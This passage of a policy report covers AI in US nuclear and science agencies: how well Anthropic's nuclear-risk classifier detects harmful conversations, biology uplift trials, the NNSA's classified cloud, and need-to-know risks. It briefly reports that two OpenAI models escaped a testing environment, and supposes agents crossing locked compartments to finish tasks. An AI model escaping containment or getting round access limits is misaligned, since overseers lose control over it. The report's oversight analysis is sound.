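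Getting all 81 benign prompts right is encouraging, but the sample is small. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7% of benign conversations would still have about a one in twenty chance of making no mistakes on this test, so at the 95% confidence level the test rules out only false positive rates above about 3.7%. The classifier missed 11 of the 219 prompts it should have flagged, so its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 91% to 97%.

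The overall accuracy figure is less useful because it depends on the mix of prompts. A program that labelled every prompt harmful would have scored 73% on this test. In real traffic, where nearly every conversation is harmless, a program that never flagged anything would be more than 99% accurate but would miss every harmful conversation.

The false positive rate matters most when harmful conversations are rare. If 100 conversations in a million were harmful and the classifier caught 94.8% of them, it would catch about 95. The table shows how many harmless conversations it would also flag.

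| False positive rate | False flags per million conversations | Share of all flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | About 37,000 | 0.3% |
| 1% | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 49% |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, a reviewer would have to read more than 100 flagged conversations to find one that was harmful. The rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for correct flags to be nearly as numerous as false ones. Anthropic would have to test about 30,000 harmless prompts without an error to show with 95% confidence that the rate was that low.

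This calculation may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that every harmless conversation is equally likely to be falsely flagged. A request for a soup recipe is much less likely to be flagged than a question about reactors. If only 10,000 of the million conversations touched on nuclear subjects and the classifier never flagged the rest, a 1% false positive rate on those 10,000 would produce about 99 false flags, roughly one for each correct flag. Anthropic says that nuclear conversations are rare but not how rare, so the published figures don't show whether the classifier is useful or produces more false flags than reviewers can handle.

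The test was probably also easier than real use. The synthetic prompts came from the same NNSA guidance as the classifier, and Anthropic refined the classifier between rounds of testing. Anthropic does not mention keeping a separate set of prompts for a final test. If it scored the classifier on prompts already used to refine it, the results would somewhat overstate the classifier's performance. Anthropic describes the synthetic prompts as clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges, and says real conversations turned out to be more complex.

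### False flags in real conversations

Anthropic added the classifier to its safeguards as an experiment and used it on a percentage of Claude's traffic. News from the Middle East had drawn attention to nuclear weapons at the time, and the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about that news.

Anthropic found that a second step, which it calls hierarchical summarisation, corrected these errors by reviewing many flagged conversations together instead of judging each one alone. For example, a single question about how soon a country could build a bomb may look suspicious, but if hundreds of people ask similar questions in the same week and mention the same news reports, they are probably following the news.

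Reviewing conversations together may be less helpful for specialists. An engineer who uses MCNP to check that stored plutonium cannot start a chain reaction has to ask about masses and shapes that also matter in a weapon. Few other people ask such questions, and news events don't prompt them. Anthropic acknowledges that an overcautious system could refuse legitimate nuclear engineering coursework. Its announcement describes the classifier as a monitoring tool, so a false flag might lead to a review of the conversation without interrupting the user's work. But engineers may not like a company reviewing their questions about plutonium.

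The classifier also flagged deliberately harmful prompts that some of Anthropic's own red teamers sent Claude as part of their routine work, without knowing that the classifier was running. This shows that it works outside the original test, but Anthropic does not say how many prompts the red teamers sent or whether the classifier missed any. Misses among real users are hard to count because the company would have to search the conversations that the classifier had passed. The share of flags that proved correct is much easier to measure, and Anthropic could publish it without revealing any of the NNSA's indicators.

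The classifier can flag only the conversations it monitors. If it monitored a tenth of all traffic, it would flag about 9 of the 100 harmful conversations in the example above. Anthropic has not disclosed what percentage of traffic it monitors.

### Whether Claude has any secrets to reveal

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety. In a 2025 WIRED article, she called Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon "security theater". She argued that a language model is only as good as its training data. If Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, she said, the classifier has no purpose.

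Khlaaf is probably right about facts that exist only in classified documents, which Anthropic should never have had. Her argument is weaker for knowledge that someone can assemble from public sources, as Howard Morland did for his article on the hydrogen bomb. Language models can also write and run physics programs, so their training data do not strictly limit what they can work out.

The classifier could also be useful even if Claude's answers were no help in building a weapon, because it flags people who seem to be working on one, and Anthropic can then investigate their accounts.

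Her criticism seems fairer when aimed at the broader promise. A good design is of little use without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to obtain. Anyone who fears detection can also run an open-weight model on their own computer, where no company sees the prompts. The classifier therefore mainly protects against people who are careless or need the best available model.

The NNSA's test results would help settle the disagreement. If its experts got nothing from Claude that they could not have found in a library, Khlaaf was right about the models of 2024, and the classifier is a precaution against later ones. If they did get something, she was wrong, but the NNSA could hardly announce this without revealing to bomb-makers that Claude could help them. Its silence is therefore consistent with either result. The NNSA continued the work after a year of testing, which suggests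 that it took the risk seriously but is weak evidence that the tests found anything.

### Extending the tests to other companies and risks

Anthropic offered to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI companies. The forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* describes a programme to develop a shared understanding of nuclear threats, tests and protections. The programme covers attacks on sites that hold radioactive material, a threat that does not require designing a bomb. An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily adopt the classifier, but it is unclear whether any has.

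The partnership with the NNSA has been in doubt since early 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). It is not publicly known whether the joint tests continued. Anthropic can keep running the existing classifier on its own servers, but it would need the NNSA's help to update the indicators or check a new version against classified knowledge.

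In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also formed an interagency taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members, including DOE and ten of its laboratories, the Defense Department, the National Security Agency, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The members were to develop new tests, assess risks together and red-team models for nuclear, chemical, biological, cyber and other dangers.

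A joint taskforce has some advantages over separate deals between one company and one agency. For example, a nuclear laboratory could put the same questions to models from several companies to see whether only one of them gives a dangerous answer. Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed in August 2024 to let the institute test their models for national security risks before public release.

When the taskforce was formed, it was uncertain whether such work would survive the change of president. In June 2025 the Commerce Department re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which kept the TRAINS taskforce and expanded it. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than 10 agencies, according to NIST's update, which did not name the new members or list any completed tests.

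### The biology tests at Los Alamos

In July 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced that it would work with Los Alamos to measure how much an AI model helps people carry out biology experiments. Experts and novices would perform harmless tasks, such as putting foreign genes into bacteria or keeping cells alive, that resemble steps in more dangerous work. They would use GPT-4o, which accepts speech and images, so a confused user could point a camera at the equipment and ask what to do next.

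OpenAI explained that its earlier tests had relied on written answers. A person can describe in writing how to use a mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules by their mass, and still fail to use one properly. Testing for that requires watching people work in a laboratory.

The experiment that followed was smaller than the plan. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), OpenAI provided the models and advice on how they work, while the laboratory designed the experiment and paid for it from its own research programme. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They recruited 10 Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The task was to make *E. coli* bacteria produce proinsulin, the molecule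 from which the body makes insulin. Five people, chosen at random, could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five had only the internet.

Three of the five people with o1 completed the task on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. Most of the failures came on the second day, when participants had to grow the bacteria to the right density and switch on the new gene. After those who had failed tried again, the totals rose to four with o1 and three without it.

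These groups are too small to show much. If o1 made no difference, chance would produce a gap in o1's favour at least as large as the first one about one time in four, and at least as large as the gap after two attempts half the time. The experimenters also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the comparison even less clear. Romero-Severson and colleagues say the study had too few participants for a statistically significant result, and describe it as a pilot to find out whether such measurements are possible.

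Its observations are more informative. In early trials with a version of ChatGPT that used video and speech, volunteers found these distracting and went back to reading text. That version also often told them to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. This problem seemed to go away when the team switched to o1, though users complained that its long answers slowed them down.

Romero-Severson and colleagues also found that the task was too easy, since most of the people without AI eventually completed it. A better test would be one that hardly anyone can pass unaided. They argue that because people differ so much in ability and motivation, future studies should record in detail how a model helps people at each step rather than aim mainly for statistical significance. This is sensible for a study of 10 people, but a government that wants to know how much a model increases a risk will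 still need a numerical estimate. As of October 2026, the partnership does not seem to have published a larger experiment or one with experts.

### What 153 novices could do with a model

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience and were given up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

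The tasks imitated building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the rest could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The companies' safety classifiers were switched off, so they could not have caused a poor result for the models.

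Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference is well within what chance would produce, but with so few successes the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

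The team had expected far more people to succeed, with rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore good evidence against a very large effect in the summer of 2025, but weak evidence that there was no effect.

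The results for partial progress suggest a modest benefit. In the cell task, 68.8% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier on average. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. They also combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

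The same generation of models had done very well on written tests of laboratory protocols and troubleshooting, where leading models outperform experts. But experts write those questions, using the right technical terms, whereas novices at a bench often don't know what to ask and struggle to recognise a bad answer. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but the requests were no more likely to be correct. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

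Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Participants had only four hours of training in using the models, which are now more than a year old. Newer models may make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, and people may have become better at using them. No comparable laboratory trial with a 2026 model seems to have been published. But participants had a fully equipped laboratory and work already divided into separate tasks, which made the trial easier than starting from nothing.

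Unlike these novices, the NNSA's red teamers knew what to ask Claude and could tell when it was right, so their tests probably showed the most that a skilled weapons team could get from it. An amateur would get less, as the Cambridge trial suggests, but nobody can measure how much less with a similar laboratory trial, because it would require giving plutonium to 153 volunteers. Even a trial limited to designs on paper would need judges with security clearances, and the government might classify the best designs, as it did with John Aristotle Phillips's in 1976.

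## The first cloud approved for secret nuclear weapons data

In 2024 Anthropic relied on Amazon Web Services (AWS) to prepare Claude for the NNSA's red teamers. AWS took on a much larger role on 30 June 2026, when the NNSA announced a cloud environment, set up with AWS, that is approved to process Secret/Restricted Data (NNSA, 2026). A commercial model in such a cloud could work on real weapons data without anyone hand-carrying its weights into Los Alamos, but it would run on a cloud company's systems.

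### What the NNSA approved

The "Secret" in "Secret/Restricted Data" is the middle of three classification levels, between Confidential and Top Secret. The NNSA did not mention Top Secret data. It listed three kinds of work for the cloud: product development and digital engineering, advanced computing and simulation, and data analytics. The laboratories that design weapons and the plants that make the parts will share tools there. The NNSA did not publish the cost, the number of users or the date its officials signed the approval.

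The claim to be first is narrow. An NNSA spokesperson told FedScoop that the AWS environment was the first to receive "enterprise authorization" for Restricted Data, so earlier clouds may have been authorized with a smaller scope. *Sandia honored with NNSA CIO awards* (Stern, 2025) describes a Sandia team that had already put Microsoft's Azure Secret Cloud and Office 365 on the NNSA's classified network, but it does not mention Restricted Data. The NNSA had also begun an AI pilot with AWS in January 2026, in what a spokesperson called "a secure, classified cloud environment" (FedScoop, *NNSA taps AWS for $10M Genesis Mission pilot*). It is unclear whether this is the same environment announced in June.

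### What an authorisation to operate is

An authorisation to operate is a government official's signed decision that a computer system may handle a particular kind of information. The official first needs to know which machines, networks and staff belong to the system, how they protect the data, and how well those protections performed in tests. Every system has some weaknesses, so the official then either accepts the remaining risk on the agency's behalf or refuses to sign. The official can later withdraw the approval.

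The approval applies to a particular system and use, not to a supplier as a whole. For example, AWS says the Commerce Department's authorisations of its cloud for unclassified work covered three named groups of data centres. Approval for military secrets has two stages. First, the Defense Information Systems Agency gives a cloud a provisional authorisation at Impact Level 6, two steps above the Level 4 that RSICC requires for MCNP. Each customer then needs approval for its own work in that cloud. The second stage is laborious enough that AWS has recruited outside firms to guide customers through it.

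A system used at several sites may ordinarily need a separate approval at each, but an "enterprise" authorisation covers the whole weapons complex. MeriTalk reports that the NNSA wants it to streamline collaboration between sites. However, a mistake in the one approval could expose data from all of them.

### How a secret cloud is separated, and which models are in it

The NNSA has not published the design of its environment, but Amazon has described the clouds it runs for other customers' secret data. Amazon says a contractor connects to one from a secure facility over a private, dedicated line rather than the internet. Each contractor has its own tenancy, with accounts, storage and networks that other customers cannot access. MeriTalk's *AWS Unveils Classified Cloud for Defense Contractors, New Funding Initiatives* describes these tenancies as part of the same Secret regions that the Defense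 Department uses.

The dedicated lines keep the public out, while software and encryption keys keep each customer's data away from the others. Separating customers matters more for Restricted Data than for most secrets, because many people with a Secret clearance have no right to see weapons information. The NNSA has not disclosed whether its environment shares a region with other agencies. If it does, keeping its data separate depends on that software working correctly.

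Neither the NNSA nor AWS has named an AI model in the environment. Amazon said it was giving scientists across the national laboratories access to "frontier AI models", but it was describing its work with DOE in general. AWS also advertises generative AI as part of its Secret Cloud. So the NNSA's cloud could probably host a frontier model, and the agency presumably intends it to, but there is no public evidence that weapons scientists are using one there. Claude would have been an obvious candidate. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) credits AWS and the software company Palantir with putting it on the Defense Department's classified networks after a 2024 deal. The government's dispute with Anthropic now makes that choice unlikely.

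### Williams's case for keeping up with industry

Brandon Williams, the NNSA administrator, defended the cloud at an AWS conference on the day of the announcement. He said his agency had been a leading customer for supercomputers for 30 years because it needed to model thermonuclear detonations. It is a small customer for AI, and GovCIO Media's *NNSA Chief Warns AI Race Demands Government Move Faster* quotes him calling all government spending on AI "a rounding error" next to industry's.

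His own budget supports the point. In *Remarks at SW21*, Williams (2026) put the NNSA's AI spending at $600 million for the year. AWS alone plans to invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for its government customers, more than 80 times as much, though presumably over several years.

Williams compares AI to a river, with industry in the middle, where the current is fastest. An agency that builds its own separate system, or "silo", drifts towards the bank, and by the time it has finished, industry has moved on. He admits that the NNSA is very good at building silos, and that it does so for security reasons. In a cloud, the operator keeps replacing the hardware and software, so the customer can keep up without starting a new procurement.

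The National Weather Service gives a more specific reason for a similar move. Traditional forecasts and AI forecasts need different mixes of computing hardware. In FedScoop's *NWS transition to cloud supercomputing could help fuel AI weather prediction*, David Michaud, who directs the service's central operations, says a cloud can change the mix quickly, whereas an on-site machine has a fixed set of processors. The weapons laboratories have the same problem because their simulations need high-precision arithmetic and AI models do not.

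The cloud helps more with hardware than with approvals. A new model still needs a security review before it can run near secret data, and a government version may lack features that make the commercial one useful. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes a US official who claimed to get as much done in 20 minutes with a Claude subscription at home as in four hours on government systems. The official was comparing Claude with GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, which did not allow users to build agents. This is one person's estimate, but GenAI.mil also runs commercial models, so buying from industry is evidently not enough for the government to keep pace with it.

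### The case for machines the agency owns

An agency that owns a computer decides what runs on it, who may use it and when to change it, and can have it designed for its own programs. According to NNSA, Galen Shipman, an advanced systems architect at Los Alamos, credits such design work, especially faster access to memory, with large gains on the laboratory's hardest problems. A cloud company that serves thousands of customers has less reason to design machines for weapons codes.

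James Wolff, the NNSA's chief information officer, has been less enthusiastic about suppliers than Williams. In FedScoop's *Nuclear agency's top IT official*, he complains that technology companies push security risks on to their customers, and that some customers learn of breaches only from the news. The NNSA is dropping one system provider after a small firm found an "incredible risk" that the usual checks had missed. Wolff did not name the provider but said much of the government still uses it.

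Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told Vincent and other reporters that relying solely on one model had been a mistake, even apart from the dispute with Anthropic, because that model might have fallen behind its rivals. By September 2026, months after the dispute began, about 90% of the military's classified systems had moved to other models.

A cloud operator can become just as hard to replace. The NNSA awarded AWS the January pilot without competition, according to Defense Daily's *NNSA Explores Pilot Project With AWS For Genesis, Fed Spending Site Says*. The contract guarantees $10 million, could reach $30.7 million, and may run until January 2029. These are small sums for the NNSA, but scientists who build their tools around one company's services may find them expensive to move. Microsoft's cloud on the classified network gives the agency some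 alternative.

Even when the laboratories own their supercomputers, they depend on Hewlett Packard Enterprise and NVIDIA to build them, though neither company can switch off a machine in a government building. The NNSA can also combine its own supercomputers with commercial cloud services. Williams describes the AWS pilot as connecting Amazon's AI and cloud software to supercomputers at the laboratories, so the heaviest simulations could stay on government machines.

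### Aires Tide, designed with AI on the agency's own computers

The NNSA's best-known example of AI in design is Aires Tide, a vehicle that measures the conditions a weapon would meet on the way to its target. It is not a weapon and contains no nuclear material. Engineers designed it on Venado and El Capitan, which the laboratories run themselves, rather than in the cloud. The agency dropped it twice from 32,000 feet over Utah in May 2026 and presented it on 24 June (NNSA, 2026).

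Williams explained the process in *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, published in War on the Rocks. Engineers entered specifications for the vehicle and its payload into a computer, which produced thousands of possible designs. Simulations on El Capitan narrowed these down. The engineers and a commercial frontier model then refined the remaining designs over several rounds, and people made the final choice. A 3D printer built the body from a nickel-chromium alloy, with the sections nested inside one another. The print was 18 inches high, but the assembled vehicle was 11 feet long.

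Williams did not name the model, though OpenAI's is the only one publicly known to run on Venado. He said that an industry team spent most of a year at Los Alamos getting its model to work there, and that the licence came with guardrails configured for national security uses. Neither detail was in the earlier announcements about Venado. The guardrail configuration suggests that the installed model refuses different requests from the public one.

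According to the NNSA, Aires Tide was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than it would have been with traditional manufacturing. Williams's essay estimates a smaller saving, "perhaps a tenfold reduction" in cost per flight test. He puts the price of an ordinary test vehicle at $1–2 million, so a tenfold saving would reduce it to $100,000–200,000 and a fifteenfold saving to about $67,000–133,000. The two claims may refer to different costs, since one concerns development and the other a flight test, and the NNSA has not published the budget or schedule behind either.

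Even if both numbers are right, they do not measure how much AI contributed. The NNSA compared a vehicle made with AI, supercomputers and 3D printing with one made in the traditional way. Printing the whole body at once avoids much of the slow machining and joining of parts, so it could account for a large share of the savings. A fairer test would give the same printer and simulations to a second team that used an ordinary optimisation program instead of a language model.

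The flights provide limited evidence about more demanding uses. An object that falls from 32,000 feet without air resistance reaches a downward speed of about 440 metres per second, while the warhead of a long-range missile re-enters the atmosphere at roughly 7,000 metres per second. The drops therefore resembled the fall of a bomb much more than the flight of a missile warhead. The NNSA called both tests successful but did not publish the criteria or the measurements, and no outside body appears to have checked the results.

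### How gathering secrets in one place weakens need-to-know

Need-to-know rules, which restrict each secret to people whose jobs require it, limit what one spy or one careless employee can give away. DOE further divides some weapons data into numbered "Sigma" categories, each with its own permission. A cloud that connects every site, with a model that can read whatever it holds, could undermine these limits in several steps:

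1. **The files move closer together.** When each site keeps its own files, someone who breaks into one system gets only that site's share. A shared cloud can preserve all the old permissions, but a single error in them now exposes more.
2. **A search system indexes the files.** It splits every document into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The index then holds some trace of every secret in the collection, and needs as much protection as the documents.
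3. **A user asks a question.** Like Terrier at Los Alamos, the system has to check the user's permissions, and it must remove any forbidden passage before it adds the closest matches to the model's prompt. If it checks only the finished answer, the model has already mixed permitted and forbidden material, and a forbidden fact can survive in a paraphrase.
4. **The model combines what is left.** The user may be entitled to read every passage, yet the answer can be more sensitive than any of them. A delivery schedule, a floor plan and a staff rota might together show when a vault is easiest to rob.

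German describes how companies that supply the intelligence agencies handle the third step. An analyst who works on Iraq, for example, gets a library that contains only documents for that task. Questions about spies in China fail because the library has no documents on that subject. Many of these systems also delete the questions and answers after each session. This stops one user's secrets from reaching another, but it could destroy the record that investigators would need to catch someone misusing the system.

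No filter fully solves the fourth step, because the law may treat the combination itself as a secret. A fast search system makes the problem worse. Someone allowed to read 10,000 reports would need 500 working days to read them all at 20 a day, and would have to know what to look for. The system can compare the same reports in answer to one question. Scientists want it for this reason, but it would help a spy with a stolen password just as much. At the same conference as Williams, Amazon's security chief, Steve Schmidt, named stolen identities and insiders as the main ways hostile states obtain defence data.

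The filter also depends on correct labels. If a clerk mismarked a report in 1965, the system will show it to people who aren't authorized to see it or withhold it from people who are. The Pentagon wants AI to help with this as well. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reports on a trial announced on 7 October. In a memo, the Pentagon justified the trial by citing the "dysfunction" of outdated classification procedures. An AI system may well label old files more consistently than tired reviewers. But if one model assigns the labels and another relies on them, a systematic error in the first could expose thousands of files at once.

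### Models trained on weapons data

Training a model on secret files removes the third step's protection, because an administrator cannot switch off what the model learned from one report for a particular user. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst quoted by German, expects that with such assistants "compartmentalization goes out the window". His company sells software for the search-based alternative, but his technical point is sound.

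One remedy is to let people use the model only if they are allowed to see everything in its training data. This is safe but excludes most of the staff. Another is to train a model for each set of permissions, but this soon becomes impractical because ten compartments can combine in 1,023 ways. A laboratory could instead train a small add-on to the weights for each compartment and load only those the user is allowed to see. The add-ons would still need testing together, and the problem in the fourth step would remain.

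The Defense Department is considering training models on secret data despite these difficulties. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the department would combine a copy of a company's model with secret data in an approved data centre. It would keep ownership of the data, and company employees would see them only in rare cases and with a clearance. It plans to start with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, to find out whether the training improves the models enough to justify it. Aalok Mehta, director of the Wadhwani AI Center, warned that a model trained on secret data might reveal an agent's name to military users without the right clearance, according to *Πεντάγωνο* on the Greek site myportal.gr.

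Los Alamos National Laboratory wants to do something similar with nuclear data. In its fact sheet *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science*, it proposes using its experimental data, "including unique weapons testing data", to build "frontier-class AI models". The models would serve both defence and research, and speed up weapons design, experiments and production.

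The attraction is that no company has these data, and a general model cannot have learned from the public internet what only a few hundred designers ever knew. But the fact sheet is partly a request for money. It calls for sustained investment and lists a government affairs adviser in Washington as its contact. It does not give a budget, the model sizes or a plan for need-to-know restrictions.

"Frontier-class" performance would also be very hard to reach. If each of the country's 1,054 nuclear tests had produced 10,000 pages of reports, at 500 words a page, they would total about 5 billion words, while companies train their largest models on trillions. Weapons data could make an existing model much better at weapons physics, but they could not replace the general training that makes it good at reasoning and writing code. The laboratory would almost certainly have to start from an open-weight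 model or persuade a company to let it modify a licensed one. Its earlier attempt with fusion papers improved an open-weight model but left it far behind the best commercial ones. Secret test data might help more than published papers did, because rival models have not been trained on them.

Less ambitious in-house projects can also be useful. The Savannah River Site (SRS) in South Carolina, part of the weapons complex, has opened its own secure AI platform, ChatSRS, to the whole site. Employees use it for research, text analysis and writing.

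### Agents near classified systems

A chatbot that searches secret files responds only when asked a question, but an agent can open files, run programs and send messages unsupervised, so it matters whether it stays within its instructions. In 2026 OpenAI admitted that two of its models had escaped from their testing environment, as podcast host Sebastian Mallaby recounts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*.

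A classified network has no connection to the internet, which would make it much harder for an agent to reach outside systems. But this isolation doesn't enforce need-to-know inside the network. Two agents working for scientists in different compartments could pass each other information that the scientists aren't allowed to share. This could happen without bad intentions, because an agent trying to finish a task might treat a locked folder as an obstacle.

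The usual precautions would help. An agent should have no more access than its user, and preferably access only to the files for its current task. Separate software that the agent cannot change should enforce those limits and record the agent's actions. A person should approve any action that crosses from one compartment to another, much as Livermore's team had to approve each new batch of MADA's simulations. These precautions slow the agent down, so a laboratory that adopts agents to keep pace with industry will be tempted to relax the limits.

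## The Genesis Mission and who may use its platform

The Genesis Mission is a DOE-led programme that aims to bring AI models, supercomputers and government data to a wide group of users, including university scientists and companies. President Trump ordered it in November 2025. It has a classified part, but its intended users are a much broader group than those of the NNSA's classified cloud, which serves people who work on nuclear weapons. The mission's director, Darío Gil, is DOE's under secretary for science and previously led research at IBM. He wants the programme to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

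### What the executive order requires

The White House order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) requires the energy secretary to build an American Science and Security Platform. The platform must offer supercomputers and secure cloud computing, AI agents, simulation and design programs, large AI models for particular sciences, datasets, and robotic laboratories that an AI system can direct.

An agent on such a platform could search old data for a promising alloy, simulate it, have a robot make a sample and use the measurements to choose the next alloy. MADA at Livermore handles only the simulation step. In December 2025 Gil told a House committee that DOE already had workflows that reserved supercomputer time, analysed the results and started an experiment, according to FedScoop's *Energy official emphasizes tempo, accountability in reaching key Genesis Mission goals*. He also said that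 some of the platform's models would have open weights and others would be classified.

One subsection of the order covers outside partners. It requires the secretary to:

- write standard partnership agreements, including agreements on sharing data and models
- set policies on who owns, licenses and sells inventions, including those that come from AI-directed experiments
- apply uniform, stringent data-access and cybersecurity rules to everyone outside the federal government, and make them comply with classification, privacy and export-control law
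- vet users and collaborators to "the highest standards" before they get access.

These provisions list what the access rules must cover but set hardly any rules themselves. The order doesn't define vetting or settle whether foreign citizens can pass it. It sets deadlines for most of the technical work but none for writing the access rules. Under a closing clause, the order creates no right enforceable against the government, so a scientist whom DOE turns away could not rely on it in court.

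Existing restrictions stay in force. A researcher with a platform account would presumably still need an RSICC licence to run MCNP, and both a clearance and an approved network to read Restricted Data. The platform must also meet supply chain security standards, which could exclude a model because of the company that makes it.

The vetting applies only to people, and the order has no procedure for deciding whether an AI-directed experiment is too dangerous to run. The legal research institute LawAI sees the order as a chance to modernise oversight of dual-use research, because AI and automated laboratories speed up work in fields such as biotechnology.

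### Which deadlines DOE met

The order counts its deadlines in days from 24 November 2025. The table converts them to dates.

| Due | Requirement | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 | List at least 20 national challenges | DOE had 26 by February |
| 22 February 2026 | Identify available computing resources | Unclear |
| 24 March 2026 | Identify the first data and models, and plan how to add more securely | Unclear; work on the data continued in November |
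| 22 July 2026 | Review robotic laboratories | Unclear |
| 21 August 2026 | Seek to demonstrate a working platform for at least one challenge | DOE showed a video on 22 July |
| 24 November 2026 | Report to the president | DOE published a fact sheet that day |

The order did not require DOE to publish these reviews, so "unclear" does not mean that it missed a deadline. FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* lists the 26 challenges and reports Gil's statement that teams were already using AI to attack the platform and test its defences. DOE's anniversary *FACT SHEET* (2026) puts the number of challenges at 33 and reports that a new supercomputer, Lux, came online at Oak Ridge in less than a year.

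Work on the data has been slower. In FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, Gil said that teams had brought hundreds of datasets up to standard but a huge amount of work remained. He distinguished data that a model can use from data that anyone can download. For example, a table of old measurements may be on a public website but lack the units or calibration records needed to interpret it.

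### What the July 2026 demonstration showed

DOE presented the platform at a summit in Washington on 22 July 2026, a month before the deadline. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* reports that the demonstration came after several delays and turned out to be a pre-recorded video, which disappointed some of the audience. From the user's side, the platform works as follows:

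1. **Logging in.** A scientist signs in with an account from their own laboratory, university or company. That institution confirms who they are, and the platform accepts its word. This is called federated identity.
2. **Choosing a model.** The scientist picks a commercial or other model through the Model Access Gateway and generates a key, a code that lets their programs send it requests. They do not have to buy access themselves.
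3. **Connecting tools.** The model can then use simulation agents, laboratory datasets and tools that DOE built with the Model Context Protocol, the standard that MADA uses. Scientists can add tools of their own.

Without the single login, a university chemist who needs data from two laboratories and a model from a company could spend months on separate accounts and contracts. Gina Tourassi, who leads computing at Oak Ridge, said the login had been an administrative problem as well as a technical one.

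A login shows only who someone is, which may be enough for an open dataset. To share an export-controlled code, the platform's operators would also need to know the user's citizenships, employer and licences, and a home university may not have checked all of these. It is unclear how the platform will handle this.

A recorded video also can't show how well the system works with thousands of users or how often it fails. Johney Green, who directs Savannah River National Laboratory, looked forward to using the platform "as it emerges", which suggests it was not yet in general use. The order required the secretary only to "seek to demonstrate" an initial capability, so the video may have satisfied the order's wording. However, the order also called for that capability to serve a specific national challenge, and FedScoop's account describes a set of tools, not progress on a particular problem.

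### Who gets access through the team awards

On the day of the demonstration, DOE announced 278 research teams, whose members will get access to the platform's models, agents and supercomputers. DOE had received more than 5,000 proposals, so fewer than 6% succeeded.

MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects* gives the number of projects that each kind of institution leads, and the American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of July 27, 2026* gives the number of participants.

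| Group | Institutions taking part | Projects led | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOE laboratories | 16 of 17 | 87 | Large teams need a laboratory or DOE research facility |
| Universities | 142 | 168 | May lead, but large teams do not need one |
| Companies | 157 | 19 | Large teams need one; companies share the cost |
| Nonprofits | 13 | 4 | Those that lobby may be ineligible |
| Other federal agencies | Not listed separately | 0 | May join a team but not lead it |
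| Foreign institutions | Not listed separately | 0 | May join a team but not lead it |

Companies make up 46% of the 342 institutions but lead only 7% of the projects, while universities lead 60%. University scientists therefore have a large part in the programme, but only those on teams that DOE selects.

Most of the awards are small. The Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026) sets them at $500,000–750,000 for nine months, with a review after six. Only a small fraction of the teams will go on to a large project, which lasts three years and typically costs $6–15 million. The others lose their funding and perhaps their access to the platform. The biggest award so far is $60 million, four times the top of that range, for an AI project on nuclear energy led by Idaho National Laboratory with 32 partners.

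A small team must include members from at least two of three groups: DOE laboratories or research facilities, companies, and universities or nonprofits. A university and a laboratory can therefore form a small team without a company. A large team must include a company and a DOE laboratory or facility. DOE strongly encourages large teams to include a university but does not require it.

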